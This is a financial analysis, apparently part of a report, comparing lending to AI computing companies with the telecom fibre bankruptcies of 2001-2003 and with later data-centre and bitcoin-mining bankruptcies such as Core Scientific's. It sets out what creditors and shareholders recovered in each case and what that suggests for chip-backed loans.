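Equinix and Level 3 avoided bankruptcy court, but many other companies that had borrowed to build fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s did not. Altman and Fanjul (2004) count 86 communications companies that defaulted on their bonds between 2001 and 2003 in *Defaults and Returns in the High Yield Bond Market*. These cases are the largest earlier example of lenders financing more digital infrastructure than customers would pay for. They are also old enough to show what creditors eventually recovered, including those who held their new shares for years.

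### Why companies built too much fibre

A fibre network costs a great deal to build and little to run. *Beyond the Turmoil*, Gerena's article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, explains that a company expected to pay for its lines and switches once and then add customers at a small extra cost. This rewarded the companies that grew fastest, so several built along the same routes at the same time, each expecting a large share of the same market. In Washington, D.C., they dug so many trenches that the mayor imposed a moratorium.

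Telecom companies' forecasts were far too high. People in the industry said that Internet traffic was doubling every 90 days, or growing about seventeenfold a year, when it was actually roughly doubling each year. Over three years, traffic would grow to roughly 4,600 times its starting level at the claimed rate and eight times at the actual rate.

Better equipment made the surplus worse. In the mid-1990s a strand of optical fibre usually carried one beam of light. Engineers then learned to send many colours of light down the same strand, a technique called wavelength-division multiplexing, and to send data faster on each. A strand that had carried one signal at 2.5 gigabits per second could now carry 80 signals at 10 gigabits per second each, 320 times as much. Every carrier could multiply its capacity by changing the equipment at the ends of its cables.

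Loans and bonds financed most of this. Telecom companies owed about $650 billion in 2001, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* The American Prospect, citing The New York Times, reported that companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fibre, only 5% of which was in use. The 5% figure exaggerates the waste, because glass is cheap compared with digging a trench and builders lay spare strands on purpose. But the companies still had to repay their debts, and the strands in use were not earning enough to do so.

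Prices collapsed once the networks were finished. A fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography that Gerena cites. A carrier whose traffic doubled each year would still have lost 57% of its revenue over those two years, while its debt payments would have stayed the same.

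### Four bankruptcies

| Company | Debt at filing | Who took control | What creditors received | Old shareholders | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom (July 2002) | $32.8 billion | Its bondholders | Most got about 36 cents on the dollar in new notes or shares | Nothing under the plan, but part of a $750 million penalty | Verizon bought it in 2006 for about $8.5 billion |
| Global Crossing (January 2002) | $12.4 billion | ST Telemedia, with 61.5% | Banks about 25 cents, mostly cash; others a few cents, in shares | Nothing | Level 3 bought it in 2011 for about $3 billion, including debt |
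| XO (June 2002) | $5.1 billion | Carl Icahn, with over 80% | Secured lenders got $500 million of new debt and nearly all the shares; noteholders got about 5% | Only rights to buy new shares | Verizon agreed in 2016 to buy its fibre business for $1.8 billion |
| Metromedia Fiber (May 2002) | more than $4 billion | Its unsecured creditors | Shares, and rights to buy more | Nothing | Zayo bought it in 2012 for about $2.2 billion |

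### WorldCom

WorldCom was the second-largest long-distance phone company in the United States. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with $32.8 billion of debts, according to the trade publication ARN, after admitting that it had invented billions of dollars of profit. Its bonds were once rated A- and were still investment grade that spring. WorldCom defaulted two months after the bonds became junk, and their price fell to between 12 and 14 cents on the dollar. Some holders had paid 40 cents a few months earlier.

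Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, applied a bankruptcy prediction model to WorldCom's published accounts. Even with the false profits included, the model put WorldCom's debt in the junk category long before the rating agencies did, though it did not show the company close to failure. Altman and Bana believe WorldCom failed because investors stopped trusting it and it could no longer refinance its debt.

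Most of WorldCom's debt was unsecured, so the bondholders held the fulcrum security and became the owners. In October 2003 the judge approved a plan that paid most creditors 36 cents on the dollar and erased $35 billion of debt, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Judge OKs MCI's Chapter 11 plan* (2003). The plan WorldCom filed let holders of its senior debt choose new shares or new notes. The company left bankruptcy in April 2004 under the name MCI.

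Two small groups of MCI creditors recovered more by holding out. One held about $750 million of securities known as QUIPS, on which the plan had offered nothing, and the other held about $235 million of debt, according to InternetNews' *MCI in Deal with Dissident Creditors*. In September 2003 the company agreed to pay the first group 44.5 cents on the dollar and to raise the second group's recovery from 36 cents to 52.7, the Herald-Standard reported. The increases totalled about $373 million, or roughly one cent for each dollar of debt that the plan erased. The main creditor groups supported the deal, presumably because a long fight over the plan could have cost them more.

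Both groups had claims connected with MCI, the long-distance company that WorldCom had bought in 1998 and whose name it later took. The plan pooled WorldCom's companies, and both groups argued that creditors of the old MCI should be paid from that company's own assets. A lender that financed chips for a neocloud's subsidiary would make the same argument if a plan pooled the neocloud's companies.

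WorldCom's shareholders received nothing for their shares under the plan, but some received money from a fraud settlement. MCI (2003) agreed to pay $500 million in cash and $250 million in new shares to shareholders and bondholders to settle fraud charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission. A 2002 law lets the agency pass penalties on to fraud victims, so this money went outside the usual order of payment. The total was less than 0.5% of the roughly $180 billion that WorldCom's shares were worth at their peak.

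The plan valued each new share at $25, but in the summer of 2004 the shares traded at about $15. Verizon then prevailed over a rival bidder, Qwest, and paid about $26 a share in cash, stock and a special dividend. A bondholder who took shares and sold them that summer recovered about 22 cents per dollar of the original debt, while one who held them until the Verizon purchase recovered about 37 cents.

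### Global Crossing

Global Crossing built what was then the world's largest fibre-optic network, much of it under the sea. Its shares were once worth more than $50 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 owing $12.4 billion, four months after one of its large customers, the data-centre company Exodus, had also filed.

Hutchison Telecommunications of Hong Kong and Singapore Technologies Telemedia offered $750 million for 79% of Global Crossing that May. In August they agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price*. The first offer valued all the new shares at about $950 million and the second at about $407 million, a fall of more than half in less than three months.

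The creditors were to get the other 38.5% of the shares, $300 million in cash and $200 million of new notes. At the buyers' price, these shares were worth $157 million and the whole package $657 million, or about 5 cents on the dollar. The Register (2002) nevertheless wrote that the banks and creditors had come out of it "quite well".

The senior lenders did much better than that average. XO, which had tried to buy Global Crossing, had paid $158.5 million for about 34% of the senior debt. It received $164.8 million in cash and shares worth $27.2 million, according to Light Reading's *XO Benefits From GX Revival* (2003). If the other senior lenders were paid at the same rate, the group received about $565 million, including $485 million in cash, or 25 cents on the dollar for loans of about $2.25 billion. By then ST Telemedia had agreed to buy the $200 million of notes itself, so creditors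 got cash instead, as Converge Digest's *Global Crossing Emerges From Chapter 11* reported. The senior lenders would therefore have received nearly all of the $500 million of cash.

Global Crossing's other creditors, with about $10 billion of claims, got most of the creditors' shares and little else. They recovered a little over one cent on the dollar at the price ST Telemedia had paid, about $10 a share. On 12 December 2003, three days after Global Crossing left bankruptcy, the shares closed at $33, which raised the recovery to about 4 cents. Level 3 bought the company in 2011 for its own shares, then worth about $23 for each Global Crossing share, so creditors who sold at the December 2003 price got more per share than those who held until the takeover.

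The case took almost two years, partly because of the buyers' nationality. Hutchison met resistance in Washington and withdrew in 2003. ST Telemedia took over Hutchison's half of the deal on the same terms, so the creditors' shares of the company did not change, according to GlobalCapital's *Global Trades Up After Hutchison Bows-Out*. ST Telemedia still had to wait for approval from the Federal Communications Commission. Foreign buyers of a failed neocloud could face similar reviews, since its main asset would be chips that the US government already restricts.

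### XO

XO sold phone and Internet service to businesses in about 60 American markets. It filed in June 2002 with $5.1 billion of long-term debt, including $1 billion of secured loans. The investment firm Forstmann Little and the Mexican phone company Telmex had agreed to put in new money, but XO expected them to try to back out, so it prepared a second plan that needed no outside investor. Under that plan, the secured lenders would exchange their loans for most of the shares and $500 million of junior secured debt, whose interest would be added to the balance instead of paid in cash, according to InternetNews.

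Forstmann Little and Telmex did withdraw. By then the investor Carl Icahn was buying the secured loans, which traded at 46 to 47 cents on the dollar during the negotiations, according to GlobalCapital's *XO Communications Falls Again On Floundering Negotiations*. When XO left bankruptcy in January 2003, companies Icahn controlled owned more than 80% of its shares, and its debt had fallen to $500 million.

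XO later sold new shares at $5 each. At that price the lenders' 95% of the company was worth about $450 million. They had recovered about 95 cents on the dollar, counting the $500 million of new debt at face value, so a buyer who had paid 47 cents on the dollar for the loans had doubled its money on paper. The new debt was probably worth less than its face value, though, because XO did not have to pay cash interest on it until it met certain financial targets.

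The unsecured noteholders, with about $4 billion of claims, got 5% of the shares, worth less than one cent on the dollar. They also got warrants and rights to buy more shares. Icahn had also bought some of these notes, which entitled one of his companies to about 1.4% of XO, but the secured loans gave him control.

Buying XO's shares at $5 turned out badly. Former creditors and shareholders had the right to buy up to 43.3 million shares at that price, according to a prospectus from XO Communications (2003). In 2008 XO needed money again, and Icahn put in $780 million for preferred shares that ranked ahead of the ordinary shares. Telecom Ramblings, an industry blog, calculated that the ordinary shares were then worth 61 cents each, or $111 million in total, behind about $1 billion of preferred shares. Icahn bought out the remaining shareholders in 2011 at $1.40 a share.

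Icahn's result was also disappointing. When Verizon agreed to buy XO's fibre business for $1.8 billion in 2016, Icahn said the price "does not represent a significant annualized return on our investment", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. He had started buying XO's debt fifteen years earlier and had since invested much more. XO's low debt did not protect it from competition, because its business customers could choose among many phone companies.

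### Metromedia Fiber

Metromedia Fiber Network leased fibre, much of it inside big cities, to phone companies and large businesses. It filed for bankruptcy in May 2002 with more than $4 billion of debt. It left bankruptcy in September 2003 as AboveNet, expecting to end the year with only about $70 million of bank debt and $73 million of cash, according to Converge Digest. Maitland's *AboveNet Rises From MFN Ashes* quotes its chief executive, John Gerdelman, as saying that a year earlier people had thought of the company as "a melting ice cube". Bankruptcy lawyers use the phrase for a business that loses value each day it stays in court.

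The unsecured creditors became the main owners of AboveNet. The plan also gave former creditors rights to buy more shares from the company at $29.95 each. At that price, the roughly 10 million shares the new company started with were worth about $300 million, or less than 10 cents for each dollar of the old debt.

Zayo, another fibre company, bought AboveNet in July 2012 for $84 a share. AboveNet had split each share into two in 2009, so a share from 2003 was worth $168. Investors who had used the rights and kept their shares got back 5.6 times their money in just under nine years, or about 21% a year, before dividends. The recovery for original creditors who had kept all their shares rose from less than 10 cents on the dollar to about 40.

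AboveNet did much better than Global Crossing partly because of where its fibre was. Gerena reported that most of the overbuilding was on long-distance routes, and that networks within cities had much less spare capacity. A company that wanted to connect two buildings in Manhattan had far fewer suppliers to choose from than one that wanted a link to Los Angeles.

### What telecom bonds recovered

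Altman and Fanjul measure recovery by a bond's market price just after default. This is what a holder could have got by selling at once, and the company may eventually pay much more or less. Their figures for each rank of debt cover all industries, though telecom companies account for a large part of the defaults in 2001 and 2002. The last row covers telecom bonds of all ranks together.

| Price after default, in cents on the dollar | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | Median year, 1978–2003 |
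|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior secured | 41.0 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Senior unsecured | 28.8 | 21.8 | 45.4 | 42.3 |
| Senior subordinated | 18.4 | 32.8 | 36.0 | 32.4 |
| Discount and zero-coupon | 15.1 | 26.5 | 32.3 | 18.3 |
| All ranks | 25.5 | 25.3 | 45.5 | 40.1 |
| Telecom, all ranks | 16.1 | 16.6 | 35.4 | 19.4 (average, 1998–2003) |

Discount bonds sell for much less than their face value and pay little or no cash interest in their early years. Telecom companies issued them because a new network has no income. Holders recover less partly because they can generally claim only the value the bond has built up by the time of bankruptcy, not its full face value.

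The median year is a fairer comparison than the long-run average, because nearly half of the senior unsecured issues in the data defaulted in 2001 and 2002, which pulls their average down to 35 cents on the dollar. Moody's puts the long-term average recovery for corporate bonds at roughly 40%, according to Investment Executive, close to the median for all ranks.

Telecom bonds that defaulted in 2001 and 2002 sold for about 40% of the usual price of defaulted bonds. They also lowered the average recovery for all bonds. The rating agency Fitch found that bonds defaulting in 2002 recovered 22% on average, or 34% without telecom, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Fitch*.

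One explanation is that too many bonds came up for sale at once. Telecom companies defaulted on about $35 billion of bonds in 2001 and more than $50 billion in 2002, and only a limited number of funds buy the debt of bankrupt companies. Altman and Bana fitted a curve to the default and recovery rates from 1982 to 2002:

recovery rate = 0.0101 − 0.1114 × ln(default rate).

If 2% of junk bonds default in a year, the formula predicts a recovery of 45%. At the 12.8% default rate of 2002 it predicts 24%, close to the actual figure. It was less accurate for 2003, when it predicted about 35% and recovery was 45.5%. The formula accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in recovery between years, though part of the link between default rates and recovery must come from recessions, which both cause defaults and reduce what companies are worth.

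Lenders to neoclouds have reason to worry about this pattern because it adds to the fire-sale effect on the equipment. If several neoclouds defaulted in the same year, their chips and bonds would be for sale at the same time.

### Who did well

The old shareholders in all four companies lost almost everything. The creditors' returns depended heavily on when they sold, as the share prices show.

| New shares in | Early price | Later prices |
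|---|---|---|
| MCI (WorldCom) | $25, the plan's value | $15 in mid-2004; $26 from Verizon in 2006 |
| Global Crossing | $10, ST Telemedia's price | $33 in December 2003; $23 from Level 3 in 2011 |
| XO | $5, in the sale of new shares | $0.61 in 2008; $1.40 from Icahn in 2011 |
| AboveNet | $30, in the sale of new shares | $168 from Zayo in 2012, allowing for the split |

No single rule about selling would have worked for all four companies. Creditors should have sold their shares in XO and Global Crossing early and kept those in AboveNet. Many could not choose, because bond funds are often not allowed to hold shares for long, or don't want to.

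Holders who sold their bonds soon after a default usually sold too cheaply. Altman and Fanjul found that defaulted bonds returned about 85% in 2003 and defaulted loans about 27%. Investors who bought WorldCom's bonds at 13 cents on the dollar and took shares made a profit even if they sold in the poor summer of 2004. But defaulted bonds as a group lost money in 2002, so investors had to choose the right time to buy.

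Companies that bought or rented network capacity after the crash also did well. Gerena describes how US LEC, a phone company in North Carolina, leased cheap long-distance capacity from the overbuilt carriers and moved customers to its own network only when it had enough of them. One analyst told Gerena that buyers could get the assets of bankrupt companies for one cent on the dollar. Buyers did best when they already had customers to put on the network, as Verizon and Zayo did. Icahn found that a low price was not enough by itself.

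The amount of secured debt mattered to bondholders as much as timing did. WorldCom had very little, and its bondholders got 36 cents on the dollar. At Global Crossing and XO, secured or senior loans made up about a fifth of the debt, and lower-ranking creditors got a few cents or less. Both companies were worth so little that the holders of those loans took most of the value.

### Fibre and chips

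Fibre lasts for decades, so AboveNet's creditors could wait nine years for customers to arrive. Hardware that loses 35% of its value every year, the rate in the earlier lending example, would be worth about 2% of its cost after nine years. At that rate, a chip lender's collateral would lose more than half its value in the 23 months that Global Crossing spent in bankruptcy.

It is unclear how well the fibre itself lasted. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studied Internet traffic during the boom, thinks that much of the fibre from around 2000 was never used because better fibre came on the market (Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network engineers). In some places companies pulled the new fibre through empty ducts left over from the boom. Odlyzko said this was an impression and asked for data. Magorian (2023), a network engineer, replied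 in the same discussion that most of the long-distance fibre was of a standard type that should still work with modern equipment. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* claims that the industry eventually used all of it. Odlyzko and Magorian may both be right, since fibre can be usable without being used, but nobody in the discussion had figures for a whole network.

If Odlyzko is right, the ducts kept their value better than the fibre, much as a neocloud's powered buildings may outlast its chips. The telecom companies owned their ducts or had long rights to use them, so their creditors got the benefit. If a neocloud rents its data centre, much of the data centre's value would go to the landlord.

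The carriers could also upgrade their old fibre with new optical equipment, which increased its capacity many times over. The extra capacity hurt the industry at first by adding to the surplus, but the upgrades let a company that came through bankruptcy offer a competitive service for a modest investment. Better software gets more work out of an old GPU, but an owner who wants the performance of a new GPU has to buy one.

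AI computing companies have financially much stronger customers than the fibre companies had. The fibre companies sold a lot of their capacity to one another and to Internet start-ups, and lost that income when those customers failed. Most fibre customers had also not made multi-year commitments large enough to cover the debt. CoreWeave's largest loans, by contrast, rely on Meta, which has a credit rating in the AA range.

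WorldCom went from investment grade to default in a few months, which shows the danger of relying on a rating alone. But its profits were partly invented, and Meta's cash flow is much larger relative to its debt. The telecom comparison fits OpenAI and other AI developers better, because they still depend on investors for money, as many telecom customers did. A loan that a neocloud takes out to serve them is closer to the loans of 1999 than the Meta loans are.

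CoreWeave's noteholders have a larger share of secured debt ahead of them than the noteholders of XO or Global Crossing did. Chip-backed loans were about 38% of CoreWeave's debt at the end of September 2026, while secured debt was about a fifth of the total at each of the telecom companies. But the chip loans should be easier to repay, because customers have already agreed to pay for the computing. CoreWeave's noteholders are better placed than XO's were while those payments continue, but could do as badly if they stop.

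The clearest difference from the telecom boom is that customers were using nearly all new GPUs in late 2026, whereas most of the new fibre was unused when that boom ended. But scarcity can end quickly, as it did for the Los Angeles to New York link, which still cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and 89% less two years later.

GPU rents could also fall a long way in a glut, though probably not as far as fibre prices did. An owner will keep renting out a chip as long as the rent covers power and housing. In the earlier example, an H100 rented for $2.35 an hour and cost $0.60 an hour to run, so its rent could fall by about 74% before the owner would be better off switching it off. Lighting another strand of fibre cost very little, so fibre prices could fall almost to zero.

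Bankruptcies can push prices down further. Gerena expected carriers to come out of Chapter 11 selling spare capacity or cutting prices to win back customers, which they could afford because they had shed their debts. The small neocloud needs $36.4 million a year to cover its loan and running costs, but a new owner that got the same cluster free of the loan would need only $10 million. That owner could charge much less, and competitors still paying for their chips would have to match its prices or lose customers.

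## Bankruptcies of data-centre and mining-host companies

Companies that run data centres or host other people's bitcoin-mining machines resemble neoclouds more closely than telecom carriers do. Like neoclouds, they need powered buildings and long leases, and their customers' commitments may be shorter than their own. Several have gone through Chapter 11, some twice, and their creditors recovered anywhere from a few cents on the dollar to full payment with interest.

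### Exodus and Cyxtera

Exodus Communications rented data-centre space to Internet companies during the dot-com boom, and investors valued it at more than $30 billion in 2000. Many of its customers were start-ups that stopped paying when their own funding ran out. Exodus filed for bankruptcy in September 2001 with $4.45 billion of debts. The British phone company Cable & Wireless bought most of the business for about $850 million, paying $575 million in cash and taking over liabilities for the rest. The cash came to about 13 cents for each dollar Exodus owed, before the costs of the bankruptcy case. Shareholders got nothing.

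Cable & Wireless had paid a low price but could not fill the buildings. Its American arm filed for Chapter 11 in December 2003, less than two years after the purchase closed. Savvis, an American network company, won the auction with $155 million in cash and about $12.5 million of assumed liabilities, roughly a fifth of what Cable & Wireless had paid. Demand for hosting then recovered, and in 2011 the phone company CenturyLink bought Savvis for about $2.5 billion.

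In 2017 CenturyLink sold its data centres, including some that had belonged to Exodus, to investors who formed Cyxtera. Cyxtera went public in 2021 through a merger that valued it at $3.4 billion. It filed for Chapter 11 in June 2023 with about $1 billion of loans, which put some of the former Exodus sites in bankruptcy for the third time in 22 years.

Cyxtera leased nearly all of its more than 60 data centres, so it had to pay rent on space it had not filled. Interest rates and electricity prices had also risen. Brookfield, an investment company, bought the business for $775 million in January 2024 and combined it with another data-centre operator. Shareholders got nothing, and lenders were owed about $950 million. If Cyxtera's $200 million debtor-in-possession (DIP) loan was repaid first from the sale price, those lenders would have shared $575 million, or roughly 60 cents on the dollar.

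Bankruptcy let Cyxtera reject its unprofitable leases, but others were valuable. Digital Realty, one of its landlords, agreed to pay $55 million to take over Cyxtera's business in the Singapore and Frankfurt buildings it leased to the company. Brookfield bought several of the other buildings from their landlords, which removed the mismatch between long leases and short customer contracts at those sites.

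### Internap

Internap, a smaller company that sold data-centre space, network connections and cloud servers, filed for bankruptcy in March 2020 with a plan its lenders had already accepted. The lenders exchanged roughly half of their term loan of more than $400 million for nearly all the shares, and the company left bankruptcy in under two months.

The quick 2020 bankruptcy reduced Internap's debt but left it a small company competing with much larger ones. Internap sold most of its data centres and its network business in 2022 and filed for Chapter 11 again in April 2023. The remaining server-rental business continued under the name HorizonIQ. Lenders had accepted shares in 2020 in place of about $200 million of debt, and those shares were probably worth little or nothing by 2023.

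### Core Scientific's collapse

Core Scientific mined bitcoin for itself and housed mining machines for other owners. Mining machines compete to process bitcoin transactions, and the winner of each round receives new coins. A miner's income therefore depends on the price of bitcoin and the number of competing machines, and its largest running cost is electricity.

Bitcoin and energy prices both moved against Core Scientific in 2022. Bitcoin fell from $68,789 in November 2021 to about $16,000 a year later, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2023), which includes its bankruptcy plan and the explanation it sent to creditors. Russia's invasion of Ukraine helped raise energy prices, and Core Scientific spent about $106 million on power in the first half of 2022.

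Celsius, a crypto lender and one of Core Scientific's largest customers, had 37,536 machines at Core Scientific's sites when it filed for bankruptcy in July 2022. Celsius then refused to pay increases in power costs that Core Scientific said the contract passed on to customers. Core Scientific had to keep buying the electricity while the two companies fought in court.

Core Scientific had also begun building in Texas and Oklahoma because bitcoin prices were high. Two sites in west Texas did not get the power the company expected, and it stopped paying the firm that was supposed to arrange that power.

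Core Scientific filed for bankruptcy on 21 December 2022 with about $4 million in cash and almost $1 billion of debt. The debt included $552 million of secured convertible notes, $284 million of loans and leases on mining machines, about $43 million of unsecured loans, and unpaid construction bills.

The noteholders were the only investors then willing to lend. They offered a DIP loan on condition that Core Scientific support a plan giving them 97% of the new shares, leaving 3% for unsecured creditors and old shareholders. The loan would also have rolled up a dollar of old notes for each new dollar lent, and Core Scientific had to repay 115% of what it borrowed.

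### How the shareholders kept part of the company

Bitcoin's price began to rise within weeks, and other lenders became interested. In February 2023 Core Scientific replaced the noteholders' loan with one from the investment firm B. Riley, secured mainly on land and buildings that the company had not yet pledged. Core Scientific paid about $6 million in exit fees on the first loan, but the new loan did not commit it to any plan, so it could now cancel the 97% deal.

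Core Scientific also rejected the Celsius contract in January, which freed space for customers that would pay. By August it had repaid $21.4 million of the B. Riley loan from spare cash. Its shareholders organised and asked for an official committee to represent them. Core Scientific resisted at first but changed its position as the rise in bitcoin's price made it possible that the company was worth more than it owed. In March the court ordered that the committee be appointed.

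The noteholders, the shareholders' committee and the company settled their dispute over the company's value in mediation, agreeing on an enterprise value of $1.5 billion. That was enough to repay every creditor in full, and under the absolute priority rule anything left belonged to the old shareholders. The table shows the terms proposed in November 2023.

| Group | Claim | What the plan offered |
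|---|---|---|
| Convertible noteholders | $710 million | $410 million of new notes, $260 million of shares and a $40 million loan |
| Lenders on mining machines | about $239 million | New secured loans, shares or a mixture |
| Other unsecured creditors | about $81 million | Shares worth 100% of the claim, with interest at 4.64% |
| Old shareholders | Whatever remained | About a third of the shares, plus warrants and the right to buy more |

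Core Scientific's noteholders had a claim larger than the $552 million they were owed when the company filed for bankruptcy, because their contract required it to repay double in some circumstances. Core Scientific disputed that clause, and the two sides compromised. Bitcoin News reported that the compromise came to $1.628 for each dollar originally lent on the notes issued in April 2021 and $1.201 on those issued that August.

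Those recoveries depended on the plan's valuation of the new shares, so the noteholders negotiated protection in case it was too high. For three years, Core Scientific would compensate them for any fall in the value of their $260 million of shares, up to $43.3 million a year. If the shares were worth $200 million after one year, for example, the company would owe them the full $43.3 million.

Shareholders received warrants, which pay off if the plan's valuation proves too low. One set let them buy shares at a price equivalent to an enterprise value of $1.875 billion. Another cost almost nothing to exercise but could be used only if the enterprise value reached $2.5 billion. Shareholders could also buy $55 million of new shares at a 30% discount, and they asked for more than was on offer.

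Judge Christopher Lopez approved Core Scientific's plan in January 2024. Bitcoin had risen from about $16,800 at the filing to more than $43,000 by then, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Miner Core Scientific to Exit Bankruptcy* (2024). Lopez remarked that bankruptcy usually wipes out shareholders. The company calculated that its old shareholders received about 60% of the new equity, counting the warrants as exercised (Core Scientific (2024)).

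The old shareholders still took a large loss at first. They received about a third of equity valued at $795 million, or about 70 cents for each of their 386 million shares. Bitcoin News put the recovery at $1.08 a share, probably because it included the warrants and the right to buy more shares. Investors who had bought into the blank-check company that took Core Scientific public had typically paid $10 a share. In November 2025 the blank-check company's backers agreed to pay $14.75 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *Core Scientific Blank-Check Deal Backers Settle Court Challenge* (2025).

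### From bitcoin to AI

Core Scientific left bankruptcy with sites in five states that could draw 724 megawatts of power (Core Scientific, 2024). The power connections turned out to be worth far more for AI than for bitcoin.

In June 2024 CoreWeave signed twelve-year contracts to put its GPUs in Core Scientific's buildings. By early 2025 the contracts had grown to about 590 megawatts, and Core Scientific expected $10.2 billion in revenue from them, or about $850 million a year. CoreWeave agreed to pay for most of the conversion of the buildings and to recover part of the cost through lower fees. Core Scientific's stock rose so much that the convertible notes issued under its bankruptcy plan turned into shares in July 2024. The company was also able to replace its 12.5% notes with convertibles paying 3%.

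Core Scientific signed AI hosting contracts much faster than it earned income from them. In the third quarter of 2025, AI hosting brought in $15 million of its $81 million in revenue. A bitcoin-mining hall needs new cooling, backup power and network connections before it can house AI servers, and this work ran late at the company's largest Texas site.

CoreWeave tried twice to buy Core Scientific, its data-centre landlord. In June 2024 Core Scientific turned down an offer of $5.75 a share in cash. In July 2025 its board accepted 0.1235 CoreWeave shares for each of its own, worth $20.40 at the time, or about $9 billion in total. The merger would have freed CoreWeave from more than $10 billion of future payments to Core Scientific. But the exchange ratio was fixed, so the offer lost value when CoreWeave's shares fell, and the investment fund Two Seas Capital campaigned against the deal. Core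 Scientific's shareholders voted it down on 30 October 2025.

Core Scientific's shareholders avoided a large risk by rejecting CoreWeave's all-share offer. At CoreWeave's closing price of $47.94 before its December 2026 financing, the 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share offered for each Core Scientific share was worth $5.92, slightly more than the cash offer Core Scientific had refused in 2024. CoreWeave's shares might have traded differently if it had owned Core Scientific's sites, but the value of an offer paid in a neocloud's shares can change greatly.

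In 2026 Core Scientific announced plans to expand its campus at Pecos, Texas, to about 1.5 gigawatts, of which it could lease out about one gigawatt. A subsidiary sold $3.3 billion of secured notes at 7.75%. The company now describes itself as a provider of data-centre space for high-powered computing, although in 2026 it was still using 300 megawatts at Pecos to mine bitcoin.

### What lenders on mining machines recovered

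Loans on mining machines are the closest precedent for loans on AI chips, because both are secured on specialised processors that lose value as newer ones arrive. The price of mining machines fell by roughly 80% between late 2021 and the end of 2022, much faster than borrowers were repaying their loans.

Core Scientific's plan valued each lender's collateral as of the filing date. These valuations are unusually good evidence because most equipment loans are private.

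| Lender | Owed at filing | Machines pledged | Value of machines | Share of loan covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassMutual | $43.7 million | 15,066 | $14.9 million | 34% |
| Trinity Capital | $26.9 million | 5,812 | $6.0 million | 22% |
| Jack Novak | $10.1 million | none found | nothing | 0% |
| Stonebriar | $7.3 million | 1,465 | $1.5 million | 21% |
| Wingspire | $2.5 million | 1,070 | $1.1 million | 44% |

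The machines were worth about $1,000 each, while the loans on them averaged about $3,400 per machine. Across all loans on machines that Core Scientific kept, the collateral covered about 22% of the debt. In a liquidation, the lenders would have had only an unsecured claim for the rest, against a company with few unpledged assets.

Problems with collateral and loan documents also weakened some lenders' claims. Core Scientific could not find the machines that secured one lender's $10.1 million loan, so the whole claim was unsecured. Trinity registered its lien on 3,227 machines only in November 2022, less than 90 days before the filing, which gave other creditors grounds to challenge it. Several agreements were labelled leases, but Core Scientific treated them as loans.

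Core Scientific's plan gave lenders a choice. MassMutual could take a $14.9 million secured loan, with shares for the rest of its claim, or a $36.6 million secured loan and no shares. With interest, the shares had a plan value of about $31 million, so the second option gave about 70 cents of extra debt for each dollar of shares given up. Core Scientific expected most lenders to prefer the debt. Creditors exchanged about $400 million of debt for shares, well above the $245 million reduction estimated in November, so some lenders probably changed their minds. By the end of 2024 the shares had more than doubled from their plan value.

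In February 2023 NYDIG, a bitcoin finance company, took back 27,403 machines and cancelled a $38.6 million loan. If those machines were worth $1,000 each, like the others, it recovered about 70%. Lenders that stayed in the bankruptcy case were later offered either 80% in secured debt or a full recovery partly in shares, but they had taken the risk that bitcoin would fall again.

Atalaya, which leased 5,770 machines to Core Scientific under what both sides treated as a true lease, did even better. Core Scientific wanted to keep the machines, so it had to make up the missed payments in exchange for a longer lease and lower monthly rent.

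NYDIG fared worse with Iris Energy, an Australian miner that borrowed through separate subsidiaries without a guarantee from the parent. By November 2022 the subsidiaries owed about $104 million on machines worth $65 million to $70 million. The machines earned about $2 million a month, while the loan payments were $7 million. Iris let the subsidiaries default and kept its buildings and power, which were not collateral for the loans. It later became IREN, an AI cloud company that signed a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft in 2025. That year it paid $20 million to settle the dispute with NYDIG.

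The Iris case matters to neocloud lenders because the parent gave up the ageing machines and put the sites to better use. Most of CoreWeave's chip-backed loans carry a parent guarantee that would make doing the same expensive. The two large loans behind its Meta contracts have no such guarantee, so their lenders rely on Meta's payments. Mining loans had no customer contract behind them, and a chip loan that outlasts its customer's contract would be in a similar position if rents were low when the contract ended.

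### Compute North

Compute North housed mining machines for other companies. In February 2022 it announced $385 million of new funding, including a $300 million loan facility from Generate Capital, which finances energy projects. It filed for Chapter 11 that September, owing up to $500 million. The start-up of a large Texas site had been delayed, and Generate had declared a default and taken control of the subsidiaries that owned two of the main sites.

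Those subsidiaries did not file, so the automatic stay did not protect their assets. Generate had lent them roughly $100 million. It bought the parent's remaining interest in them for $5 million and went on running the sites. In January 2024 it sold both sites, with 390 megawatts of capacity, to the mining company Marathon for $178.6 million. Generate almost certainly recovered its loan, although it spent more money on the sites before the sale.

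Marathon had been a Compute North customer with about $50 million in deposits, and had invested about $30 million in the company's preferred shares and an unsecured loan. Its machines were safe because it owned them, but its deposits became unsecured claims in a liquidation. A neocloud customer that had prepaid without a lien would also have an unsecured claim.

### The small filings of 2025 and 2026

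RELLIS Campus Data and Research Center, a data-centre developer in Bryan, Texas, filed for bankruptcy in November 2025 with assets and liabilities each between $10 million and $50 million, according to Bondoro's *Filing Alert* (2025). It expected to have money to distribute to unsecured creditors. A developer in that position has land, permits and perhaps a power agreement, but no income.

NFN8 Group, a Texas bitcoin miner, filed for bankruptcy in February 2026. According to ElevenFlo (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the court filings, the company had raised money by selling several thousand machines to more than 250 investors and leasing them back for fixed monthly payments. It could not keep up those payments after Bitcoin's 2024 halving, which cut the number of new coins miners receive. A fire in late 2025 cut its revenue by as much as half.

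The 250 investors believed they owned machines that would pay a steady income. If a court treated their leases as disguised loans, those who had not registered a lien could end up as unsecured creditors. They would also have to distinguish their machines from the more than 5,000 that NFN8 owned outright.

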